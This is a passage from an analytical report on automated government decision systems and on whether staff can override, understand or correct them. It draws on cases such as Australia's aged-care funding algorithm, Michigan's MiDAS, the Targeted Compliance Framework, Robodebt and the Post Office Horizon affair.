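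Poland had the same imbalance. Counsellors had to type a justification for changing a profile, and a message highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded all changes. If an interview and a justification each take five minutes, every override takes as long as interviewing another client. A counsellor who is only fairly sure that the program is wrong may therefore have good reason to accept its answer, even when overriding it would be better for the client.

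Written reasons for overrides give an agency information it needs to repair a faulty rule. The Polish ministry produced a report in 2014 on why counsellors changed profiles, which it could not have done without such reasons. But an agency that asks for reasons only for overrides learns nothing about the approvals. Asking for them in a random sample of overrides and approvals would give it better information and reduce the extra work of disagreeing. An extra step doesn't always deter people, though, since screeners in Allegheny sought a supervisor's approval when they thought it worthwhile.

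#### Blame, managers and convenience

Interviews with the Allegheny screeners suggest that their employer still influenced how much they relied on the score. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues found that this reliance depended partly on organisational pressures and incentives, as well as on what screeners knew about the case and the tool's limits. Screeners also knew that the model predicted outcomes over years, while they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. Some of their disagreement with the score therefore came from this difference in time frame.

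According to AlgorithmWatch, counsellors in Poland feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. Changing a profile made the counsellor responsible for it, so it was riskier than accepting a bad profile, which she could blame on the program. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that even staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it, and that their reluctance depended on policy and on how each office was run. Some offices treated the computer's answer as final, and others used it as one part of a broader assessment. They all had the same software, so the difference must come from the clients, the staff or the managers.

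Accepting the system's profile could also be convenient. A counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that it was "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of people in the lowest profile, because it left her more time for those she could help. Moving someone out of that profile would have added to her work. Job centres also earned bonuses for placing people in jobs, which gave them a reason to concentrate on the most promising clients. An official may therefore accept an output because it suits her, even if she doesn't trust the system, and training about automation bias would not change this.

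### Measuring lost skill

All of these pressures affect officials who still know how to judge a case. It is harder to establish from interviews whether they keep that ability after years of using a system, because they may not notice it fading. Researchers have measured this in medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, uses this rate to study four Polish centres that introduced an image-recognition system at the end of 2021. The system marks suspicious areas on the screen, and doctors used it in some examinations but not others. The study compares the detection rate in examinations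 without AI in the three months before the system arrived with the rate in the three months after.

Before they had access to AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found them in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The result fits the idea that they had come to expect the system to show them where to look, and searched less well without it.

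But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The four centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully whether or not they had used AI. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors had managed without it before. If AI helps at all, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that working conditions had worsened. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never received the system, so it is harder to separate these explanations. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the fall may reflect a change of habit that doctors could reverse.

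A benefits office differs from a clinic in many ways, and a hand-coded program that returns a refusal may affect its users differently from one that highlights parts of an image. But the clinics could detect a decline because they knew how often their doctors found adenomas before the system arrived. Most agencies have no such baseline for their officials. An agency that plans to introduce a system could create one cheaply by having staff decide a set of seeded cases unaided, then repeating the test with new cases each year.

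## Inquiries into cases where staff could not change the result

In Australia's system for funding care at home, the law bars staff from changing the computer's result, whereas the officials in the previous section could change it but usually didn't. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on this system in October 2026. The department that runs it has also released some of its staff's emails about the ban.

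The system covers older people who apply to Support at Home, a programme that began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 established clinical tests. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets a priority category, which affects how long the applicant waits. The eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an April 2026 commentary in Hindustan Times. A result one level too low can therefore cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

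Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do for herself, and the second covers how well her needs are already met, for instance by a husband who cooks. The third adds "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office, calls the algorithm "rules-based", and the legal rules do spell out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations, formulas with weights estimated from data. The whole algorithm is a fixed calculation that an expert could read, and it is much simpler than a language model.

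An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. She has to follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025, which the department says allow only the algorithm's funding level for ongoing home support. So she must approve the result before it takes effect, but she can't reject it. Assessors still help write the support plan and approve some services, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, but only within the limits the result sets.

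### How the override disappeared

The department's early plans left open whether a person would make the final decision. The department trialled the questionnaire for three months from April 2023, collected 22,002 assessments, and asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside human funding decisions. Its remit did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting the results affect anyone's funding. One problem it noticed was that assessors rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

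By mid-October 2025, about two weeks before the launch, officials were exchanging emails about what the new law allowed. In one email, an official wrote that delegates must decide funding levels using the method in the rules. In another, an official said some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue", which seems to mean nobody had the legal power to depart from the algorithm. The department blacked out most of the discussion before releasing it, so the emails don't show who made the decision or what alternatives they considered.

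On 31 October, the day before the launch, the department issued a new manual. Assessors could override the tool to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care, but not to move somebody from one level of ongoing home support to another. In its talking points, the department called this a clarification. It was franker in its list of expected questions, one of which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used their judgement when they filled in the questionnaire.

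The override button stayed in the software, but assessors who pressed it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessor's employer through contract management. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that other released emails show the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override. If so, the minister knew about the restriction in advance, though perhaps not its effect.

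The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, an openly critical trade press report, objects that the department blamed assessors for wrong results while forbidding them to correct those results. The department has a point if an assessor entered a wrong answer, but not if the formula mishandled correct answers, because the assessor had no control over that.

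### Does barring overrides make the system fairer?

The department's main reason for the ban is that people with similar needs should get similar funding, whichever assessor visits them. The argument is serious because discretion can make decisions less fair, as it seems to have done among the Kentucky judges in the previous section. A confident family might talk an assessor into a higher level of funding that someone who lives alone might not think to ask for.

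Overrides could also be expensive. The department has said that aged care funding is limited, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The funding levels are about A$9,600 apart on average, so moving 10,000 people up one level would cost roughly A$96 million more a year. Assessors see the applicant but not the budget, so most of their overrides would probably be upwards.

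But a fixed formula guarantees the same result only for the same answers, and different assessors may answer differently about the same person. As the Hindustan Times commentary points out, each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and these errors add up. If each test independently had a 5% chance of being misleading, an assessor who used four tests would have a 19% chance of at least one misleading result, and one who used all 11 would have a 43% chance. Not every misleading result would change the funding level, but when one does, an assessor who doubts the level can't adjust it and has to find the faulty answer instead.

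The ban may also lead staff to use discretion in less visible ways. Polish job counsellors could steer a client's profile through the answers they chose. An Australian assessor who thinks level 4 is too low could describe the applicant's difficulties as slightly more serious. Nobody knows how often this happens, but it would be harder to detect than an override with a written reason.

A formula can also be consistently wrong. If it underrates people whose illness is getting worse quickly, it will underrate all of them, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. To check for such errors, the department would have to compare the assessments with the care that people turned out to need and how well they did with it. The same commentary found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts had used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. The algorithm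 is therefore modelled on the judgement of experts who never met the applicant, and an assessor who meets the applicant cannot change the result.

Even the savings are uncertain. According to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), a Senate committee's interim report blamed flawed scoring for severe delays that drive up costs, and some people end up in hospital before they receive support. A hospital stay can easily cost more than the help at home that would have prevented it, but without figures on how often this happens, we can't compare the added cost with the A$96 million.

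The department could test its argument cheaply by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen, while still applying the algorithm's level, and sending a second assessor to a random sample of the same people. If the two assessors often disagreed, the department would be right to worry about discretion. If they agreed with each other but not with the algorithm, the problem would more likely be the algorithm.

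### Reviews, referrals and the Ombudsman's report

Applicants have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider their funding level. About 800 had done so by April 2026, according to the Hindustan Times commentary. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it kept up that pace, it assessed over 90,000 people in the first five and a half months of the new programme, and fewer than 1% of them asked for a review. As with override rates, a low figure could mean that people were satisfied or that they saw no point in asking. Many of them didn't know how the tool had arrived at their funding level, so they would have struggled to say what was wrong with it.

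A review can correct a mistake in the answers, but if the answers are right, the rules that bind the delegate appear to bind the reviewer too. The applicant is then in the same position as the woman in the maternity case, whose reviewer reruns the program on the same dates.

In July 2026 the government announced that assessors could refer a result to the department if they thought it was wrong, though they still can't override it. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the Ombudsman doubted this procedure was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review for some decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

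The Ombudsman's own inquiry had begun in April with a narrow scope. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that his office was examining complaints about the system but was not examining the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

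The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026 concluding that the department had run the system unreasonably. According to Orange City Life, he thought the department had not understood important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them. This fits the emails from the previous October, in which officials were still working out who had authority to do what.

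Anderson also found that the public had no adequate explanation of how answers become results, and called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both were right in a sense, because anyone with the equations could read them, but the rules left out the third layer. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but thought it still unclear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results, which would be a good test of whether the department had published enough.

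The department defended the algorithm by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25, which it had used to improve the formula. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws. A large number of assessments also doesn't show that the results are right.

He also criticised the supervision of assessors. According to UA.News, the department had not enforced its contractors' quality controls or checked that all assessors had the necessary clinical qualifications. This weakens the department's argument for consistency, since the formula's results depend on what assessors enter. It also complicates Anderson's main proposal, because the value of an override depends on the competence of the person using it.

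That proposal, one of ten recommendations, would change the law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. He also called for an independent clinical evaluation, a review of the underlying law and rules, clearer information about how to appeal, and stronger audits. He found that the department had failed to meet two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated debt scheme. One was to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a way to seek review. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

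The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. Ministers promised to consider the report and announced an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. The opposition has proposed a bill that would restore assessors' discretion, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask to be reassessed, according to HelloCare (2026). The Senate committee also called for a legal power to override in its interim report.

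#### What nobody measured

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or measure how often they were wrong, so Orange City Life's summary, which says that many were inappropriate, should not be taken as an estimate. In one complaint he received, a family said that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such a case may be a sign that something is wrong, but an agency that assesses 200,000 people a year would receive some distressing complaints even with an excellent formula.

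The report shows that officials couldn't correct a wrong result, but not how many results were wrong. It also doesn't show whether an override power would make results more accurate overall, because nobody knows which results assessors would change. But accuracy isn't the only reason for an override. It is hard to justify making a delegate sign a result that the delegate, the assessor and the family all agree is wrong, even if such cases are rare.

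### A risk score without reasons

Dutch benefits staff could check applications by hand, unlike the Australian assessors, but this power was of little use to them. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. The model learned from past cases and gave each application a score between 0 and 1. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International describes the model as a black box and reports that the civil servant who reviewed a high-scoring application received no information about why the score was high.

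This official could decide that nothing was wrong, but she couldn't tell whether the score came from an implausible number of childcare hours or from the applicant's nationality, which the model counted as a risk factor. If she had known the reason, she could have checked the hours with a telephone call or objected to the use of nationality as improper. She knew only that she was supposed to find something. The parents couldn't rebut the suspicion either, because nobody could explain it to them.

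Much of the harm in the scandal came from a harsh reading of the law rather than from the model. Under this reading, parents who couldn't prove a small part of their costs had to repay the entire benefit. The highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Even a caseworker who knew the reason for every score would have had to apply it to any parent with a missing receipt. Some of the best-known victims came under suspicion because a team of human investigators had targeted their childminding agency. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the report of a parliamentary committee in December 2020, criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

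### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a rule-based program that compared what claimants and employers had reported and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any staff involvement. The agency later counted how many of the program's results were wrong, a count the Australian inquiry did not do for the system it examined.

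In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how this worked. The program sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter of the year. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first ten weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other three. The program would assign her $500 for each of the thirteen weeks, so she would appear to have hidden $1,500 of wages. It would then send her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't reply within ten days, it would record a finding of fraud, and she could have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount.

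The agency re-examined its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette gives the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Who made the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
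| The program with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

If the two groups of cases had started out alike, staff would have thrown out about 86% of the false accusations. That is much better than halving the error rate, which is how people often read these figures. Out of 100 accusations, 15 would be true and 85 false. For 44% of the confirmed findings to be wrong, staff who kept all 15 true accusations could have kept only about 12 false ones, so they would have thrown out the other 73.

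That would be remarkably good, and it seems more likely that the groups were different to begin with. For example, staff may have handled more of the cases in which the claimant had replied or the evidence of fraud was better. The figures also leave out accusations that staff dropped, and we would need to know how many there were to judge their work. "Some staff involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a click.

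Even on the most generous reading, staff approved about 9,900 false findings of fraud. Michigan's experience is therefore a good reason not to let a program accuse people by itself, but it does little to show that adding a person makes the accusations reliable.

Cases like MiDAS are unusual, because governments rarely open an inquiry into a system that works. Many agencies have programs that staff can't override, such as those that calculate a pension from a birth date and a contribution record, and most of their results are presumably correct and uncontroversial. We therefore can't learn from inquiries how often systems without an override fail, or whether they fail more often than others. Inquiries also hear mainly from people who got too little, because someone who receives too high a funding level has no reason to complain. They are much better at establishing what the law allowed, what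 staff could see and what happened to the warnings, because they can answer these questions from documents and testimony.

### Complaints that never reach the rule

These cases involve three separate obstacles, and removing one leaves the others in place.

| System | Could staff change the result? | Could they see the reasons? | Did complaints correct the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian aged care | Not for ongoing home support | Only partly, at least until October 2026 | The Ombudsman found that the department made too little use of them |
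| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, when they reviewed a file | No | Not for years |
| MiDAS, automatic findings | No member of staff took part | Claimants got little explanation | Appeals corrected single cases |

The Dutch official could already override the result but didn't know the reasons for it, so granting an override power would have helped little. Publishing the Australian equations helps an assessor explain why a result is wrong, but she still can't change it. An official with both the reasons and the power to override could still correct only one case at a time, as in the maternity example.

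The last obstacle, which affects the most people but gets the least attention, is that a successful appeal corrects only one case. In Michigan, a claimant who won her appeal cleared her own name, but the agency kept using the program to accuse others of fraud on the same grounds. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, a few months after claimants and a trade union sued it in federal court.

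In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch benefits office, wrote that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside, and it did not become public until 2020. She had the relevant expertise, had read the files and had reached the right conclusion, so she needed somebody who was obliged to answer her, rather than better training or a clearer explanation.

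In Australia, the Ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to SocialMag. Eight hundred requests for review provide useful information even if most fail. For example, if 60 came from people with the same illness and the same low funding level, the department would have good reason to examine how the formula treats that illness. Someone would have to sort the requests by cause and have the authority to propose a change to the rules.

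### Computed budgets for disabled people

Australia's disability scheme, the NDIS, is moving in the same direction, although the evidence is more about its plans than its results. For years the agency that runs it has calculated a "typical support package" for each person, which a human planner could then adjust. A proposal to base budgets on standardised assessments by outside contractors failed in July 2021, when state and territory ministers refused to support it.

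A law passed in 2024 revived part of the idea. Under its new planning system, legal rules set out how an assessment of a person's needs determines her budget. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that a computer program would generate these budgets and that staff would have no discretion to change them. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, treats the disability and aged care schemes as examples of the same problem, unaccountable algorithms judging people's needs. It is unclear how many disability budgets the new method has set so far.

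The plans go further than the aged care rules by limiting the tribunal that hears appeals. According to the Guardian, the tribunal could send a person back for another assessment but could not change her budget directly. If the first assessor recorded her needs correctly and the formula was at fault, a second assessment would give her the same budget.

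## Inquiries into cases where senior officials did not know what the system was doing

Unlike the aged care delegates, Natalie James, who heads Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), had the power to order a stop to benefit cancellations, and she did so in July 2024. By then the cancellations had been unlawful for more than two years, and apparently nobody in government had noticed for most of that time.

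Senior officials can also stay ignorant while people below them know what is wrong. This happened, to differing degrees, in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the UK Post Office's Horizon affair and the secret US bombing of Cambodia.

### A discretion that the software never offered

The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed Australians who miss appointments or don't look for work. Its hand-coded software has run since July 2018 and handles about 640,000 people a month. Someone who fails an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits in six months, and two reviews of whether she can meet her obligations, she enters the "penalty zone". Her first failure there costs her one week's payment and her second costs two. Her third cancels her payment, so she loses four weeks' money and has to apply again.

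DEWR sets the policy and runs the compliance software. A separate agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits, and its staff decide whether somebody in the penalty zone had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required them to cancel the payment after a third failure without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse still had to consider whether cancelling was the right response. The government gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

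The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that nobody changed the software, which cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse, and that officials did not consider the new question either. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but only 16% of the people using the employment service.

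DEWR's staff believed the amendment only described what already happened. The policy team assumed the department's lawyers knew about the automatic cancellations, while the lawyers assumed the policy team knew the new wording did not support such cancellations. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and called a discussion "critically important". Four days later, after a meeting, DEWR repeated that nothing would change, and Services Australia raised no more concerns. Its question was probably the best chance to prevent the fault, but DEWR answered it while still holding the mistaken assumption.

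#### Checks that shared the mistake

Both agencies had quality checks, but these missed the fault. DEWR tested its software against "business rules", the written instructions that programmers turn into code. Those rules still required cancellation, so the software passed. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but its staff believed that the law supported these cancellations. Seeded cases would also have missed the fault if the people who wrote them had shared that belief. However, a tester who used the missed morning appointment in the government's explanation of the amendment as a test case would have found the fault quickly.

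The 2022 law also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness and transparency. DEWR drafted one, then delayed issuing it to keep it consistent with the government's wider response to Robodebt. More than three years after the law passed, DEWR still had not issued it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued a framework and revised it later.

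Some staff did know about another fault, which had caused the software to keep certain people in the penalty zone for too long since 2018. DEWR's IT staff identified the error in April 2020, but the department's assurance staff did not uncover the wrongful penalties until July 2023. The head of a department is no more aware of a fault that only her technicians know about than of one that nobody knows about, but in this case she could have learned of it by asking them.

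#### From a lawyer's question to a pause

The missing discretion came to light by accident. On 11 September 2023, in a meeting about a related matter, government lawyers remarked that the software might be imposing penalties inconsistently with the law. DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), a set of released briefings and letters, gives the sequence:

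- DEWR formally asked for legal advice on 20 October 2023.
- It received a draft on 25 March 2024.
- In late May the lawyers told DEWR to treat that draft as provisional.
- They withdrew it on 3 July and gave their new preliminary view.
- James paused the cancellations the next day.

The Ombudsman thought James had enough information to act in March. James replied that she had no advice based on all the relevant facts until July. The withdrawal of the March draft partly supports her, but she didn't need certainty to order a pause. A mistaken pause would have let a few people escape a penalty, a smaller harm than wrongly taking four weeks' income from somebody already below the poverty line. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 360 came after the lawyers first raised the question, and about 120 after the March draft.

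James did not announce the pause, and her staff first briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024. During those months, people who had lost money had no official notice that they might have a claim.

#### Forty-five cancellations after the order to stop

On 24 September 2024 DEWR paused another kind of cancellation, for people who did not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The software went on to cancel 45 people's payments under this provision before the end of the year.

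DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) concluded that DEWR had lacked adequate controls to stop automated processing that conflicted with a new policy. In June 2025 Deloitte was still urging DEWR to prevent the compliance software from sending Services Australia cancellations that had been paused.

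Officials who use software don't face the resistance that Frederick the Great met from his administrators, but somebody still has to turn their orders into code. DEWR found the 45 cases through its own monitoring, though only after the payments had stopped.

### Buying assurance from outside

In December 2024 DEWR hired Deloitte, for A$439,142, to examine whether the software followed the department's policies and the law. Deloitte's team interviewed staff and read documents, as well as about 370 business rules and more than 10,000 lines of code. The firm said it could not provide assurance that the framework worked reliably or produced results fully consistent with the law.

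DEWR's briefings record that only 23% of the business rules could be fully matched to legislation. Programmers had patched the code so often that any change risked causing new faults, and one repair led to wrongful penalties for 73 people. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) adds that the team received no record of the human decisions that the law required. In two of three publicly acknowledged incidents, the code did what its programmers intended, but they had misunderstood the policy, so testing whether the code ran as designed could not have found the fault.

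Deloitte nevertheless advised against suspending the whole framework, because known software defects had harmed only 1,326 people in five years. It put this at less than 0.01% of cases, compared with 5% to 6.5% when people process data by hand. That comparison is weak because the percentage appears to count every person again each month, for a total of about 38 million cases, and most of those people were not close to being penalised. It also leaves out the 964 people whose payments the agencies cancelled without considering the discretion. For that kind of decision, the error rate was effectively 100%. The percentage also covers only detected errors, and errors in this system had gone undetected for years.

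The review was also narrow in scope. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), it left out the systems of partner agencies such as Services Australia and did not examine human decisions, although the unlawful cancellations involved both agencies' systems and a decision that an official should have made. Deloitte's team also could not inspect live data and had a limited view of older code. The firm called its work advisory and did not claim to follow auditing standards.

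#### Errors in the assurance report

DEWR's *TCF Assurance Review* (2025), a file of released emails and checks, shows how the department handled Deloitte's report. On 1 July 2025, before the final version arrived, DEWR sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including several broken links. It published the report on 14 August. Later that month, a journalist asked about a passage that the report attributed to a judge in the Amato case, which had helped end Robodebt. The court's orders contained neither the passage nor the two numbered paragraphs that the report cited for it.

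DEWR then checked the references. It marked as accurate a citation that placed an article by the law professor Terry Carney in the *Monash University Law Review*, but Deloitte's corrected version gives the journal as the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. The staff had apparently found the article but not noticed that the journal was wrong.

Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI, and DEWR asked it to repay the last A$97,587 of the fee. Language models are well known to invent sources, but it is unclear how many of the errors came from one. The firm issued corrected reports on 26 September 2025 and said its findings stood.

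The review's findings probably still hold, because they rest mainly on the code, the rules and interviews, and DEWR and the Ombudsman reached similar conclusions. But a department head who can't read code has to judge a technical review partly by what she can check, such as its quotations, so false quotations give her less reason to trust the rest.

### The second report and the state of the pauses

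The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, found that DEWR was not compensating people fairly. By 1 December, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. DEWR had not recommended immediate compensation for about 310 others. People who wanted to claim more had to find old records themselves, although the government had made the error. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), James accepted the recommendations that concerned her department.

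The report also criticised DEWR's oversight of the contracted firms that set most people's obligations and record their failures to meet them. Services Australia often found that people these firms had penalised could not have met their obligations. DEWR also rated firms "moderate" on some criteria when it lacked the data to judge them, so anyone reading the ratings would have mistaken missing data for average performance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman told DEWR to write "not assessed" instead.

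The software's inputs could also be false. Some firms entered an appointment after its scheduled time and then recorded that the person had missed it. DEWR counted about 1,248 appointments a month with wrong bookings or results of this kind in August 2023, and about 456 in July 2025. Some may have been clerical mistakes, but the software, working correctly, would still penalise someone for missing an appointment she had never known about. DEWR could detect these cases without relying on anyone's honesty by comparing the time of the entry with the time of the appointment.

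James added two more pauses in March 2025, and as of September 2025 all reductions and cancellations for failing these obligations remained on hold. She had promised not to resume them until DEWR could show that the process complied with the law. The second report also mentioned concerns about the four-week provision. It cited a Guardian report of an analysis that put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000, compared with the 964 for which DEWR was arranging compensation.

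Suspensions, which stop a payment temporarily, continued. ACOSS (2025), a national council of welfare organisations, counted 1 million in the previous year. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, reported that suspension notices from contracted firms rose from 504,000 in one quarter of 2025 to 618,000 in the next. The two groups must be counting different things, since the notices in those two quarters alone total more than 1 million.

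### Robodebt: warnings that stopped partway

Robodebt also used simple hand-coded rules. It averaged a person's annual income from tax records and treated any conflict with her fortnightly reports as a possible debt. Michigan's MiDAS program averaged quarterly pay in much the same way. If she couldn't disprove the Robodebt claim, she had to pay. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

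This problem, unlike the missing discretion, was known before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced the warnings through the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, and the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme and later became Services Australia.

In late 2014 lawyers and policy staff at Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful. A February 2015 brief to the minister, Scott Morrison, still indicated that the plan would need legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the following month said it would not, and did not explain the averaging. The commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It also found Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice had changed. He rejected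 the findings against him.

Later warnings came from people who had seen the results. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote directly to Campbell about debts she believed were wrong. Managers responsible for the scheme handled her complaint, and the scheme continued. The Ombudsman investigated that year, but the commission found that the departments had misled his office. His April 2017 report recommended improvements but did not settle whether averaging was legal.

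From March 2017, Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and his rulings were not published. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services similar advice in draft, but officials never asked the firm to finalise it.

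The courts settled the matter in 2019. Madeleine Masterton sued in February, and the department dropped her debt. That could have prevented a ruling, but Deanna Amato brought a second case. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on constitutional matters, concluded that the method was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, and on the 27th, nearly five years after the first legal advice, the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid.

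In the commission's view, removing people from the process was a key cause of the harm. But putting a person back at the end of the process would not have got the 2014 legal advice to cabinet. A minister who asked to see all the legal advice on the scheme, including drafts, would have been much more likely to learn what the lawyers thought.

### Horizon: what directors and ministers heard about remote access

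The state-owned UK Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office made the people running the branches repay them. More than 900 were convicted in cases based on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

Much depended on whether anyone else could change a branch's accounts. If nobody could, a shortfall looked like the branch's error or theft. In fact staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could add transactions remotely. The Post Office denied this for years, although it received several warnings:

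- In 2011 its auditors, Ernst & Young, criticised the controls on Fujitsu staff with privileged access.
- In 2014 Deloitte, hired to review assurance over Horizon, described a way in which Fujitsu could insert balancing transactions into a branch's accounts.
- In 2016 the barrister Jonathan Swift noted Deloitte's finding in a review for the Post Office's chairman, Tim Parker, and recommended further work.

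The directors did not all see these warnings in full. Witnesses at the public inquiry disagreed about how much of Deloitte's work the board saw or understood. After taking legal advice, Parker did not share Swift's review with the full board. He sent the minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, a letter summarising the review, not the review itself. She had asked for a fresh look at the affair, but she depended on the organisation under suspicion to tell her the findings.

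The chief executive, Paula Vennells, had asked about remote access in January 2015, before appearing in front of a parliamentary committee. She wrote to colleagues, "I need to say no it is not possible", and asked them how the Post Office could be sure. She may have wanted the truth, and she later told the inquiry that she had trusted colleagues too much. But telling them which answer she needed made that answer less informative, because anyone who knew of a problem had to contradict the chief executive to report it.

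In December 2019, in a lawsuit brought by 555 Post Office branch operators, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the operator's knowledge. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, had testified about remote changes, and Fujitsu's own witnesses had to correct earlier statements. By then, operators had been disputing shortfalls for nearly twenty years.

The Post Office could have blocked this evidence in several ways. It dismissed the independent investigators, Second Sight, in 2015 and tried to have the judge removed during the lawsuit. The claimants needed outside funding to continue the case, and most of their £57.75 million settlement went on its costs.

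The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with human suffering and compensation. But its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, also concluded that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. He left the full account of individual responsibility to later volumes. Until those findings are taken into account, it is safer to describe the information directors received than to infer how much of it they understood.

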